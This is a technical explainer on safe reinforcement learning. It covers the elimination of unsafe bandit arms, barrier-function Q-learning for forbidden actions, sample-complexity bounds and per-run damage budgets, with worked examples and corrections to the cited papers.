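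For a machine at the limit, the score rises by an average of 0.0207 per pull. Dividing the threshold of 4.605 by this and adding one pull gives 224, which Castellano and colleagues state as the bound on the expected number of pulls of any unsafe machine. This bound is slightly too low, because the score always crosses the threshold on a damaging pull and can overshoot it by up to 0.693. Allowing for the overshoot, a machine at the limit lasts between 223 and 257 pulls on average. Machines that do damage more often are dropped sooner, and one that does damage on a fifth of its pulls lasts about 50.

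The gentler rule accepts much more damage, since a machine at the limit does damage more than 20 times before the learner drops it. A larger α or a wider slack shortens the test:

| Slack ε | α | Average pulls before dropping a machine at the limit of 0.1 | Damage rate above which the learner eventually drops every machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 111 to 145 | 7.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 223 to 257 | 7.2% |
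| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1,820 to 1,910 | 9.0% |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 7,790 to 7,970 | 9.5% |

Castellano and colleagues call the test inconclusive for machines with damage rates between μ − ε and μ, but the last column shows that the outcome is certain for some of them. With a slack of 0.05, any machine with a damage rate above 7.2 per cent has a score that rises on average, so the learner will eventually drop a machine that does damage 8 per cent of the time, even though it is within the limit.

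A better test could not save many pulls. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove a lower bound on the average number of pulls for any test that is sure to catch unsafe cases and wrongly rejects safe ones with probability at most α. With the settings above, the bound for a machine at the limit is 223 pulls.

Their theorem also shows why the test needs slack. Without it, the test would have to keep 99 per cent of the machines at exactly 10 per cent damage and still catch every machine above that. Any such test needs at least 8,500 pulls on average on a machine at 11 per cent, and about 830,000 on one at 10.1 per cent. The average can be finite for each unsafe machine, but it has no upper limit as the damage rate gets closer to 10 per cent.

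### A thousand machines

Castellano and colleagues tried the test on 1,000 simulated machines with damage rates drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2 and a limit of 0.1, so about half were unsafe. They picked machines uniformly and averaged 16 runs for each setting. Raising α or ε reduced exposure but made the learner discard more safe machines. A matching simulation in their 2020 conference paper showed exposure levelling off once the unsafe machines were gone. The mean time to find an unsafe machine was below the bound, which applies only to the average, and some machines took longer.

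The mean had to be lower because most unsafe machines in the simulation had damage rates well above the limit. With a slack of 0.05 and α = 0.01, the average over damage rates from 0.1 to 0.2 is roughly 100 pulls, less than half the number for a machine at the limit.

The theorem's guarantee for safe machines covers only those with damage rates at least ε below the limit. With ε = 0.05, it excludes about 250 of the roughly 500 machines that meet the limit. Around 140 of these have damage rates between 7.2 and 10 per cent, and the learner would drop them all if it kept pulling for long enough, whatever the value of α. Even with α = 0.01, the learner can therefore lose far more than 1 per cent of the acceptable machines.

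### Bounded exposure and growing regret

In an ordinary bandit problem, the usual measure of failure is regret, the reward lost by not pulling the best machine every time. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that for any learner that does well across all such problems, regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. Expected exposure, however, stays below a fixed number however long the learner continues, a contrast that Castellano and colleagues call "stark".

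Suppose one machine pays out 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. If the better machine starts with a bad streak and the learner gives up on it, the learner loses, on average, a tenth of a payout per round for ever. To guard against this, the learner has to retry machines that look worse from time to time, and it can never stop doing so entirely.

The safety problem is easier partly because the learner compares each machine with a fixed number instead of with another unknown machine. For learners that aim to maximize reward, *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits* (2013) shows that regret can stay bounded if the learner knows the best machine's average payout and a minimum gap between it and the rest, but not if it knows only the gap. The limit and the slack give the safety learner similar information.

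Exposure also leaves one kind of mistake uncounted. When the test wrongly drops a safe machine, exposure does not rise. If that machine happened to pay best, regret grows by the same amount every round from then on. So the result does not show that safety can be learned at a bounded cost in every sense. It shows that the number of unsafe pulls can be bounded by a learner willing to lose some good machines for good. (Zero tolerance avoids this trade, because one damaging pull is proof.)

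*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) describes a learner that seeks reward while avoiding machines whose average risk is above a threshold. It estimates both reward and risk optimistically, so it treats machines it has rarely tried as potentially rewarding and safe. Its regret and its number of pulls of unsafe machines both grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. That may be an acceptable trade-off, because logarithms grow slowly. Going from a million rounds to a billion raises the logarithm by only 50%.

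### The search has no announced end

Both elimination rules find every unsafe machine in finite expected time, but the learner cannot tell when it has found them all. Under zero tolerance, 300 pulls without damage are good evidence against a damage rate of 1 per cent, but almost no evidence against a rate of one in 10,000. The bound on exposure does not help, because it depends on the damage rates, which the learner does not know.

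A designer who knows the lowest rate at which an unsafe machine can do damage can set a stopping time for the search. If there are ten machines, and each unsafe one does damage at least once in a hundred pulls on average, then 6,600 rounds of uniform random choice are enough to find all the unsafe machines with 95 per cent probability, however many of the ten are unsafe. This follows from Castellano and colleagues' bound on long searches, with the correct sum restored.

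The sequential test never classifies a machine as safe either. Wald's original version had a second threshold, at which the tester accepts the item and stops testing. Castellano and colleagues left it out because a learner that can accept a machine will sometimes accept an unsafe one, and they wanted to catch every unsafe machine with probability one.

The test also assumes that damage rates stay constant. With the limit at 0.1 and the slack at 0.05, a machine that does no damage in its first 1,000 pulls has a score of about −54. If it then breaks and does damage on every pull, the learner needs 85 more pulls to drop it. A designer who expects machines to wear out would have to limit how far the score can fall.

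### When the damage report is wrong

So far D has always been correct. Suppose instead that the sensor misses real damage with probability u and raises a false alarm with probability q on pulls that do none. The learner then sees reports from machine a at the rate

μₐ(1 − u) + (1 − μₐ)q

and both rules work on this rate instead of μₐ.

Under zero tolerance, if the sensor raises one false alarm per 1,000 pulls, a flawless machine lasts 1,000 pulls on average, and a learner that continues indefinitely eventually drops every machine. If the sensor instead misses half of all damage but raises no false alarms, the learner never drops a flawless machine, but a machine that does damage on 1 per cent of pulls lasts 200 pulls on average instead of 100 and does damage twice on average instead of once.

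The sequential test tolerates some false alarms. With a limit of 0.1, a slack of 0.05 and α = 0.01, a machine that never does damage has at least a 99 per cent chance of never being dropped, provided false alarms occur on no more than 5 per cent of pulls. For a machine that does damage on 3 per cent of pulls, the same guarantee holds only up to a false-alarm rate of about 2 per cent. If some damage goes unreported, the learner may never drop an unsafe machine. For example, a machine that does damage on 12 per cent of pulls, with half of it unreported, produces reports on only 6 per cent, which is below the limit of 10 per cent.

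If the designer knows the sensor's error rates, they can correct for them by converting the limits into report rates before running the test. Suppose the sensor misses 20 per cent of damage and raises false alarms on 2 per cent of safe pulls. True rates of 10 and 5 per cent then become report rates of 9.8 and 5.9 per cent. These are closer together and so harder to tell apart, which raises the average number of pulls for a machine at the limit from 223–257 to 399–443.

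The same approach can work when a designer wants no real damage but the sensor gives one false alarm in a thousand pulls. The test compares a report rate of 0.1 per cent, from a flawless machine, with one of about 1.1 per cent, from a machine that does damage once in a hundred pulls. With α = 0.01, the learner drops a machine after two reports in its first 20 pulls or three in its first 260. Detecting the damaging machine takes between 281 and 427 pulls on average, roughly three or four times as many as with a perfect sensor. The learner keeps at least 99 per cent of the flawless machines.

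These calculations assume that errors are independent. A stuck bumper switch violates this assumption because it signals damage on every pull. If all the machines share that switch, the first test, with its limit of 0.1, will drop every new machine after seven pulls.

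## Learning forbidden actions from a yes/no damage signal

When a slot machine does damage, the signal arrives on the same pull, so the learner knows which machine to drop. The walker in the Ledge example has a harder problem because the signal arrives one step after its mistake, which is to go forward from Ledge. If it slips, that step comes with D = 0, and D = 1 arrives on the next step, on Slope, where no action could have prevented the damage. A learner that dropped only the actions that came with D = 1 would rule out every action on Slope and keep going forward from Ledge.

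Assured Q-learning handles the delay between a decision and the damage it causes. Castellano and colleagues proposed it in *Assured RL* and added proofs and a robot experiment in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. The learner keeps two tables, a Q table for reward and a barrier table B for damage. It marks an action in B if the action did damage or led to a state where every action is already marked. Marks can therefore spread backwards from the damage to the decision that caused it.

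### The barrier function

The definition uses the fact that log(1 − D) is 0 when D = 0 and minus infinity when D = 1. For a policy π, let

B^π(s, a) = E[ log(1 − D₁) + log(1 − D₂) + log(1 − D₃) + … ]

where the learner starts in state s with action a and then follows π. If damage has any chance of occurring, however small, the average includes minus infinity with a positive weight and is itself minus infinity. Otherwise every term is 0. No other value is possible.

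The barrier function B* is the best of these over all policies:

B*(s, a) = max B^π(s, a)

B* is 0 if some way of continuing after action a rules out damage, and minus infinity if none does. In the Ledge example, B* is minus infinity for any action on Slope and for "forward" at Ledge, and 0 everywhere else. It is 0 for "short" at Start because the walker can still turn back at Ledge. For a policy that always goes forward from Ledge, B^π(Start, short) is minus infinity because of the policy's next action.

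A learner that has B* can stay safe without planning ahead. If B*(s, a) = 0, the step cannot do damage, and every state it can lead to has at least one action with value 0. So a learner that always picks an action with value 0 never does damage and never runs out of such actions. A policy that looks only at the current state is feasible exactly when it never chooses an action whose value is minus infinity. The sum has no discount factor, so damage on the thousandth step counts as much as damage on the first.

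The price of this simplicity is that B* contains no information about degrees of risk. *Assured RL* relates the barrier to the probability q of damage under a policy. If a run ends at the first damage, this probability satisfies

q(s, a) = E[ D + q(s′, a′) ]

and the barrier is 0 exactly when q is 0. On Slope q is 1, and for "forward" it is 0.1, or one in a million on a safer ledge. The barrier is minus infinity in all three cases.

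### Why Q equals Q plus B

To put reward and damage into one number, Castellano and colleagues redefine the action value so that it includes the barrier terms:

Q^π(s, a) = E[ (r₁ + log(1 − D₁)) + (γr₂ + log(1 − D₂)) + … ]

They then prove what they call a separation principle:

Q^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) + B^π(s, a)

This equation forces B to be 0 only when Q is finite. If the policy never does damage, B is 0 and the equation is trivial. If it might do damage, Q and B are both minus infinity, and their sum is still minus infinity. The proof requires bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1, because a return that could grow without limit might offset the minus infinity. For example, with rewards of at most 10 and γ = 0.9, the discounted return cannot exceed 100.

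For example, if a walker starts down the short way, turns back and then takes the long way, its first action has a Q of 5.9 and a B of 0, so Q + B is also 5.9. A walker that starts down the short way and keeps going forward earns 8.1 on average before damage is counted, but its Q and B are both minus infinity.

The equation doesn't split Q into a reward part and a safety part, since the Q on the right still contains the damage terms. The separation comes from the definition of B, which has no rewards in it. A learner can therefore work out which actions are feasible from the damage signal alone, before anyone has decided what to reward, and keep the result when the task changes. The equation justifies a practical step in the algorithm: after each ordinary Q-learning update, the software adds B(s, a) to Q(s, a). This does nothing to an unmarked action and sets a marked one to minus infinity.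 The optimal values then satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[ r + log(1 − D) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

(The later paper's printed version of this equation leaves out the reward and the discount factor.)

### The update

Every entry of the B table starts at 0. After each step from s to s′ the learner computes

B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max B(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Each of the three terms is either 0 or minus infinity, and a single minus infinity is enough to mark the action. The terms correspond to three reasons for a mark: the action already had one, it has just done damage, or it has just led to a state with nothing left to try.

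(*Assured RL* at one point defines D the other way round, with 1 for a safe step. Its update only works if D = 1 means damage, which is how the later paper defines it.)

Unlike the Q-learning update, the barrier update has no step size and never removes a mark. If the damage signal is correct, no mark needs to be removed, because each one records either damage that happened or a step into a state where every action has been shown to be unsafe. Each mark is therefore proof that damage is possible whatever the learner does next.

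The table needs to start at 0 because more than one table can satisfy the equation behind the update. Suppose someone closes the long way, so the walker can avoid a fall only by moving back and forth between Start and Ledge. Then "short" and "back" are each safe if the other is. The equation holds when both entries are 0, which is correct, but also when both are minus infinity. A table that starts at 0 keeps the correct values because it changes only on evidence, while one that started at minus infinity would stay there.

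*Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in systems without randomness, every solution to the binary Bellman equation except the one that forbids everything describes a region where the system can stay safe forever. A wrong solution may therefore rule out good actions, but it does not permit fatal ones. If the values are stored in a table, starting them at 0 is enough to avoid the solution that forbids everything, but a neural network can still drift into it during training.

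### One fall on the ledge

The walker starts with no marks and tends to choose the ledge because "forward" usually earns 10 immediately. Suppose it has only one possible move on Slope.

| Step | D | Best entry in the next state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First slip: forward from Ledge to Slope | 0 | 0 | No mark |
| The fall from Slope | 1 | 0 | Marks the move on Slope |
| Second slip: forward from Ledge to Slope | 0 | −∞ | Marks "forward" at Ledge |

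When the walker first slips onto Slope, the only move there is unmarked, so "forward" keeps its 0. The walker then falls, and the update marks that move. The next time the walker slips, the only move on Slope is already marked, so the update marks "forward" too. From then on the walker always turns back at Ledge, and once the Q table has adjusted, it takes the long way from Start.

With a slip probability of 0.1, two slips take 20 tries of "forward" on average. With a probability of 0.01, they take 200 on average, and about one walker in twenty needs more than 470. The designer no longer has to choose λ, which had to be above 27 on the first ledge and above 371 on the second to make the walker turn back. But the walker still has to slip twice to learn anything about slipping, and the way damage is recorded doesn't affect how often slips happen.

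The mark also lasts, because the walker never takes a marked action again and so has no later successes that could offset it. A penalised walker with a constant step size, by contrast, usually returned to the ledge after 29 successful crossings.

If the walker has two possible moves on Slope, it has to fall once with each before Slope has no moves left. The third slip then marks "forward", which takes 30 tries on average with a slip probability of 0.1. The barrier table passes damage information back no faster than Q-learning with a penalty, which also needed three slips before any of the penalty could reach Ledge.

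*Assured RL* adds a rule that can prevent the second fall. When a run reaches a state with no permitted actions, the software ends the run and treats the step into that state as damaging. In a simulator, the walker then falls only once. On a real ledge, the walker would still fall a second time, because Slope is irrecoverable and ending the run doesn't stop the slide. Outside a simulator, the rule helps only if something beyond the learner's control, such as a safety rope or a person with a free hand, can prevent the damage.

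If the long way also carried a tiny risk, the learner would eventually mark it as forbidden too, and the walker would move back and forth between Start and Ledge forever, as it did with a very large penalty.

### Damage that comes several steps later

The delay on the ledge is one step. It is much longer for the speeding car, whose sensor reports D = 0 thirteen times before it reports D = 1. Suppose for simplicity that the car can only brake and that every run repeats exactly. The first run marks the last braking step. The second marks the step before it, since that step now leads to a state with no permitted actions. The marks move back one step per run, so the fourteenth run marks the first braking step and the fifteenth marks the decision to drive that fast. Only the first of these fifteen runs includes a collision if the software can end runs early; otherwise, all fifteen do.

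The lag L measures this delay for a whole problem. Castellano and colleagues sort the doomed states into layers and define L as the number of layers. Layer 1 contains the states in which every action may do damage immediately. Each later layer contains the remaining states in which every action may either do damage immediately or lead to an earlier layer. The sorting ends when no more states qualify. On the ledge, Slope is the only doomed state, so L = 1. Ledge is not doomed because the walker can turn back.

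Much of the delay comes from the order in which the learner processes its experience. If the software stored each run and applied the updates from the last step to the first, one collision would mark all fourteen braking steps and the decision to speed. On the ledge, a single slip would be enough, halving the expected number of tries from 20 to 10. The updates remain valid in reverse order because each relies only on a step that happened. Storing the runs takes some memory, and the method works only if the learner can recover the whole chain of states from its records. It also doesn't help with branching, since a state with three possible actions still needs evidence against all three.

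### How many samples it takes

The main theorem concerns a learner that can sample any action in any state whenever it likes. In each round it picks uniformly among the state-action pairs without marks, takes one step from there, and updates the B table. Let T be the number of rounds until the table equals B*, let |S| and |A| be the numbers of states and actions, and let ρ be the smallest non-zero transition probability. Then

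E[T] ≤ (L + 1) × (|S||A| / ρ) × log(|S||A| + 1)

The proof reuses the result on slot machines. Castellano and colleagues compare the learner with a slower one that has to finish each layer before it can mark anything in the next. When the slower learner reaches a layer, it has already marked every action in the layers before it. Each time it samples an unsafe action in the new layer, that action is detected with probability at least ρ, either because it does damage or because it leads to a state where every action is already marked. Each layer is therefore the problem of finding unsafe machines under zero tolerance, with state-action pairs in place of machines. There are L such layers and a final stage for unsafe actions in safe states, such as "forward" at Ledge, which gives the factor L + 1.

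The formula needs two corrections. The logarithm should again be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which is slightly larger. The definition of ρ is too narrow. Suppose an action always leads to the same next state but does damage once in 1,000 tries. Its only transition has probability 1, but detecting the damage takes 1,000 samples on average. The proof works if ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any combination of next state and damage report.

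The Ledge example, with three intermediate states on the long way, has eight state-action pairs. With L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the printed formula gives 352 rounds and the corrected one gives 435. The true average is 78 rounds. On average, sampling the move on Slope, which marks it, takes 8 rounds, and sampling "forward" and seeing it slip takes another 70. About 12 of the 78 rounds involve an unsafe action, and exactly one ends in a fall. Castellano and colleagues call their bound "admittedly loose" and say it is meant to show that the time is finite and what it depends on.

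Exposure cannot exceed the number of rounds, so the same formula also bounds exposure. Multiplying that bound by 1 + log(1/δ) gives a number of rounds that is enough with probability at least 1 − δ.

Castellano and colleagues compare this with the number of samples needed to find a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best. Ignoring logarithms, that number grows as

|S||A| / ( (1 − γ)³ ε² )

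and they conclude that learning what is safe is much more efficient, since a single event is enough to show that an action is unsafe. With γ = 0.9, an ε of 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the near-optimal formula comes to 100,000 per state-action pair. On the ledge, the barrier formula comes to (L + 1)/ρ, which is 20.

The comparison depends on ρ, however, which appears in only one of the formulas. With L = 1, the barrier formula becomes the larger one once the rarest event has a probability below one in 50,000. A learner that only has to come within ε of the best return can ignore a one-in-a-million accident with a modest penalty, because the accident hardly changes the average. A learner that has to find every unsafe action must keep sampling until the accident happens. So learning safety is easier when the dangers are fairly common, and can be much harder when they are rare.

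In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues take a more direct route. They point out that feasibility depends only on which transitions and damage reports are possible, and not on how likely they are. The learner can therefore list every outcome it has seen and work out the forbidden actions from the list. If every possible outcome has probability at least μ, the list is complete with probability at least 1 − δ after

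N = (1/μ) × log( 2|S|²|A| / δ )

samples of each state-action pair. The argument is short. The chance that N samples miss one particular outcome is at most e^(−μN), there are at most 2|S|²|A| outcomes to miss, and adding up the chances gives δ. The lag does not appear in the formula, because the learner does the backward reasoning on its records after the sampling is over. For the ledge, with eight states (counting Goal and the ground below Slope), two actions and δ = 0.05, it gives 86 samples of each action when μ = 0.1 and 855 when μ = 0.01.

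### A maze with walls

The first experiment uses the maze from *Assured RL*, where bumping into a wall counts as damage. Alongside the 1,000 standard Q-learners, Castellano and colleagues trained 1,000 assured learners with the same settings (γ = 0.9, step size 0.1, exploration 0.1). The reward was 10 for reaching the goal and 0 for moving around. After a collision, the learner began a new run from the state it was in just before. A learner that had not reached the goal after 100 steps went back to the start.

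The assured and standard learners improved at a similar rate, measured by the number of steps they took to reach the goal. The assured learners' total collisions levelled off, but the standard learners' kept rising throughout training.

The levelling off follows from the rules of the maze. Moving into a wall always causes a collision immediately, so the assured learner marks each wall-facing move after one collision and never makes that move again. The total number of collisions therefore cannot exceed the number of wall-facing moves. Because the damage is never delayed, the experiment does not test whether marks spread backwards correctly, which is the part of the method that goes beyond the slot machines.

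It also shows little about the value of a separate signal. The standard learner received a reward of minus infinity for each collision, which permanently set the Q table entry for that state and action to minus infinity. If every action in a state has that value, the Q-learning update passes it back to the action that led there. The standard learner's Q table therefore ends up marking the same actions as a B table would. The learner kept hitting walls only because its random exploration could still pick the marked actions. If the software had excluded them, the two learners would have behaved the same way.

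The maze isolates the benefit of never exploring an action that the learner has already found to be unsafe. An infinite penalty can provide the information for this because it can't be mistaken for an ordinary reward. It is in effect a damage signal sent through the reward channel. With a separate signal, the designer can also change the rewards without losing the marks on unsafe actions, and can use finite penalties or none at all.

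### A robot in a room

The second experiment tests the other advantage, that the barrier can be learned first and used for a task later. Castellano and colleagues used the simulated robot described earlier, which moves at a constant 0.5 metres per second around an obstacle in a room 5 metres wide. Every half second it chooses a new direction to turn towards. It cannot brake and takes time to turn, so when it is close to a wall and facing it, it may have no safe choice left.

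The method needs a table, so they divided each coordinate into 21 values, and the robot's angle and its choice of direction into 8 each, giving 28,224 combinations of state and action. The robot then practised for two million episodes. Each began in a random state and ended after 100 steps or at the first collision. At each step, the robot picked at random among the unmarked actions. The training therefore took at most 200 million steps, or about 7,000 per combination on average.

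With the barrier in place, Castellano and colleagues trained the robot to travel from one corner of the room to a circle around a point 4 metres away. The reward at each step was minus the distance to that point, with 100 added for arriving and 100 subtracted for a collision. They also trained a standard Q-learning robot with the same rewards and settings (γ = 0.99, step size 0.1, exploration 0.1) but no barrier. At several stages of training, they tested each robot on 100 runs without exploration.

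The robot with the barrier reached the goal on all 100 runs at every stage. The standard robot reached it on 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. When both succeeded, the robot with the barrier was usually faster, even though it stayed further from the obstacle.

Unlike the failures in the maze, these collisions happened because the standard robot's learned values favoured actions that led to them, since the test runs had no random exploration. The rewards may explain some of this. A robot that wanders indefinitely at 3 metres from the goal receives −3 per step, for a discounted return of −300 with γ = 0.99, while an immediate collision gives only about −100. Until the robot has learned how to reach the goal, crashing can therefore give a higher expected return than continuing. A larger collision penalty, or a reward that didn't punish every extra step, might have helped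 the standard robot a good deal.

The comparison also leaves out the training needed to learn the barrier. The robot with the barrier had practised for two million episodes before the task began, at least 40 times as many as the standard robot had in total. Its early episodes included collisions, since the learner can only find the walls by hitting them. For a single task, a fair comparison would give both robots the same number of steps or collisions. The case for the barrier is much stronger if the designer wants a hundred tasks done in the same room, because the barrier has to be learned only once.

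The paper also describes only one robot of each kind, so the 100 runs measure how reliable that robot's policy is, not how often training would produce a reliable one.

The robot probably gives the obstacle a wide berth because the table's cells are large. Each is about a quarter of a metre across, the distance the robot covers in one step. If the robot hits the obstacle from one corner of a cell, the learner forbids that action throughout the cell, even from positions where it would be safe. The error can build up, because once a cell has no permitted actions, the learner also forbids actions that lead into it. The extra caution did little harm in this experiment, but in a narrow doorway it could close off the only route.

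### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a correct damage signal and the ability to sample any action in any state. The first assumption fails in the robot's room, because two positions in the same cell can lead to different outcomes. The theorem therefore does not cover that case, and the evidence there is good results from one simulation.

Sampling at will is realistic in a simulator that can place the walker directly on Slope, but a learner in the world has to get there through its own actions. Suppose it reaches a dangerous spot only by making the right choice between two actions ten times in a row. Random exploration gets there on average once in 1,024 runs. If the risky action at that spot slips 1 per cent of the time, seeing two slips takes about 205,000 runs on average, compared with 200 samples for a learner that can start there. Castellano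 and colleagues offer their experiments as evidence that the method also works with ordinary episodes, but their time bound does not cover such episodes.

An entry of 0 in the barrier means only that the learner has found no evidence of danger so far. This may not matter during training, because a learner that rarely visits a place is also rarely in danger there. It matters when the designer changes the reward and keeps the barrier, because the new reward may lead the learner to places where all the entries are 0 because it has hardly been there.

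Errors in the signal do more harm here than with slot machines, because their effects spread. If a sensor raises a false alarm on one step in 1,000, a walker that keeps to the four-step long way gets its first false alarm after about 250 runs. The alarm marks a step with no alternative as forbidden, and within three more runs the mark spreads back to "long" at Start. The walker then never takes its only safe route to Goal again, so no later success can restore that route, whereas a walker trained with a penalty would have recovered.

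Missed reports are less serious. If the sensor misses half of all falls, the walker with one move on Slope needs two falls on average to mark that move and one more slip to mark "forward". With a slip probability of 0.1, this takes 30 tries on average. A late report can be worse than a missed one. If it arrives after the walker has returned to Start and taken its next step, the learner marks that step instead, which could permanently forbid "long".

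As with the slot machines, the learner cannot tell when it is done, even with a perfect signal, because it does not know ρ or L. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that no algorithm can remove this difficulty. In their example, a learner has to find out which of two actions can lead to a forbidden state. Both actions nearly always leave it where it is, but with a small probability p, one leads to a harmless state and the other to the forbidden one. After N samples, the chance that it has seen nothing happen is (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 samples and p equal to one in a million, that chance is 99.9 per cent, and a learner that has seen nothing happen can only guess. If it guesses wrong and repeats the action for ever, it will reach the forbidden state with probability one.

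For any N the designer picks, some value of p makes it too small. Yang and colleagues show that this holds even if the learner can sample any state and action. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that no algorithm can guarantee a near-best chance of staying safe forever if the number of mistakes it may make first depends only on the size of the problem and the accuracy required. Algorithms with a comparable guarantee do exist for discounted rewards, where very rare or very distant events hardly affect the total.

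A guarantee therefore needs outside information. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023) describes earlier methods that obtain a guarantee by assuming the learner knows either the smallest non-zero transition probability or which transitions are possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* also relies on such knowledge, because the learner can use its formula for N to determine when to stop only if the designer can supply μ.

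A designer who supplies μ is promising that no danger is rarer than μ. On the ledge, a designer who sets μ to one in 1,000 can stop after 8,541 samples of each action. If the real chance of a slip is one in 100,000, there is about a 92 per cent chance that the learner will have seen no slip and the table will still have a 0 for "forward".

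## Allowing a fixed amount of damage in each run

The barrier table suits a designer who wants no damage at all. Other designers can accept a little, such as a robot that scuffs a wall or two on each round, provided that no single round goes badly wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, Castellano and colleagues let the designer set a whole number Δ, the damage budget, and require

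P( D₁ + D₂ + D₃ + … ≤ Δ ) = 1

No run may contain more than Δ damaging steps, except with probability zero. The damaging steps are again summed without discounting. Setting Δ = 0 gives the strict constraint.

### Why the current state is not enough

Their example has one state and two actions. Going left gives a reward of 1, causes one unit of damage, and leaves the learner in the same state. Going right ends the run with no reward and no damage. If Δ is 5, the best plan is to go left five times and then right, for a total reward of 5.

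A policy that depends only on the current state cannot carry out this plan, because the state is the same before the first move as before the sixth. It can only go left with some fixed probability p each time. The chance of six lefts in a row is p⁶, which is above zero unless p is zero. Even p = 0.1 breaks the constraint on one run in a million. The only such policy that satisfies the constraint always goes right and earns nothing.

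In an ordinary Markov decision process, policies that see only the current state can earn as much reward as policies that remember the whole history. This is also true under a constraint on expected cost, but not under a limit on the damage in each run. Remembering the whole history is impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run, but the learner only needs to know the current state and how much damage it has already done.

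### Adding the budget to the state

The remedy uses a counter K for the remaining damage budget, which starts each run at Δ and falls by one whenever D = 1. The software adds K to the state, so the learner sees the pair (s, K). It also replaces the damage signal with a new one, which is 1 only if the learner does damage when K is already 0. Damage within the budget lowers K but does not trigger the new signal.

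The enlarged problem requires that the new signal never be 1, which makes it the zero-damage problem from the previous section. In the left/right example, the single state becomes six states, one for each value of K from 5 to 0. Going left is safe when K is at least 1 and forbidden when K is 0.

Castellano and colleagues prove that every policy with a full memory in the original problem has a counterpart in the enlarged one with the same expected reward, and that the counterpart satisfies the constraint exactly when the original policy does. In the enlarged problem, policies that depend only on (s, K) can do as well as any others.

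Tracking K makes the table Δ + 1 times as large. If the learner filled in a separate barrier for each value of K, it might have to discover the same hazard at K = 3 and again at K = 2. But an action that is safe with a budget of 2 is also safe with any larger budget. The learner therefore needs only one number for each state and action, which is the smallest budget that makes the action safe.

### The minimal budget

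That number is the minimal budget k*(s, a), the smallest K with which the learner can take action a in state s and still be certain of finishing the run without overspending. A policy satisfies the constraint exactly when it never takes an action whose k* is greater than the current K. The minimal budget obeys the recursion

k*(s, a) = max over s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over every possible next state s′, and d is 1 if the step to s′ can do damage and 0 otherwise. The recursion takes the worst next state and the best next action because the learner controls only its actions. In the left/right example, going right needs a budget of 0, and going left needs 1 + 0 = 1.

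A small change to the Ledge example gives larger numbers. Suppose the fall from Slope no longer ends the run but lands the walker in a gully. The only way out leads back to Start and causes a scrape one time in a hundred. The fall and the scrape each count as one unit of damage. The iteration sets every entry to 0, then applies the recursion to the whole table repeatedly until no entry changes.

| Action | At the start | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
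|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb out of the gully | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fall from Slope | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| "Forward" at Ledge | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "Back" at Ledge, "short" and "long" at Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After the third pass the table is correct. Going forward from Ledge needs a budget of 2, because the walker may slip, fall and then scrape itself on the way out. "Short" still needs 0, since the walker can turn back.

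With Δ = 1, the walker is never allowed to go forward. With Δ = 2, it can go forward until it slips, but after that it must take the long way, even if it climbed out without a scrape and has one unit left. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a slip probability of 0.1, this plan is worth about 8.58, compared with 7.29 for always taking the long way.

As with the barrier table, the iteration has to start from zero because the recursion has many solutions. For example, adding 7 to every true value, including the one for Goal, which leads only to itself, gives another solution. When the iteration starts from zero, the entries never fall and never exceed the true values, because applying the recursion to a table of smaller numbers never gives larger ones. Castellano and colleagues prove that the entries reach the true values.

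Some entries never stop rising. Suppose each attempt to leave the gully causes a scrape and fails half the time. The walker needs two attempts on average, but no number of attempts is certain to be enough. The minimal budget is therefore infinite, and no finite Δ permits "forward". Some designers will find this too harsh, but it follows from requiring certainty. The calculation can still finish, because the software can stop raising an entry once it exceeds Δ.

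### What the learner has to find out

The recursion does not use probabilities, so the one-in-a-hundred scrape counts as a full unit, as it would however likely it was. As with the barrier, the learner therefore needs only a list of each action's possible outcomes, and the sample bound from the previous section still applies. The rarest outcome in the gully version has probability 0.01, so 855 samples of each action in each state are again enough with 95 per cent probability.

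The bound does not depend on Δ. The learner samples the original problem, without the counter, and one set of samples gives the minimal budgets for every Δ the designer might choose later. But the learner must distinguish the values of K to find the most rewarding permitted policy.

The list's accuracy depends on the damage reports. If the sensor can raise a false alarm on any step, the learner will eventually count damage as possible on every step. The four-step long way then appears to need a budget of 4, and a walker with Δ = 2 has no permitted action at Start. If the sensor later misses a fall during a run, K stays one too high, and the walker can exceed its damage budget even while taking only the actions its table permits.

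### An average of five, or never more than five

Suppose the designer of the left/right problem instead limits average damage to 5 units per run. Among policies that depend only on the current state, the best one goes left with probability 5/6 each time. It goes left five times per run on average, so its average reward is 5, the same as when every run is limited to 5 units of damage.

Individual runs vary widely. One in six ends immediately with no reward. The chance of more than 5 units of damage is (5/6)⁶, or about 33 per cent, and the chance of more than 10 is about 13 per cent. To cut the share of runs above 5 units to 1 per cent with a policy of this kind, the designer would have to lower the average limit to 0.87, and the average reward would also fall to 0.87.

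Castellano and colleagues also tried a version in which going left does damage only 60 per cent of the time. The learner with a budget of 5 keeps going left until it has done damage five times, so it always earns at least 5, and 8.3 on average. The average-limited policy earns the same on average, but less than 5 in about 43 per cent of runs.

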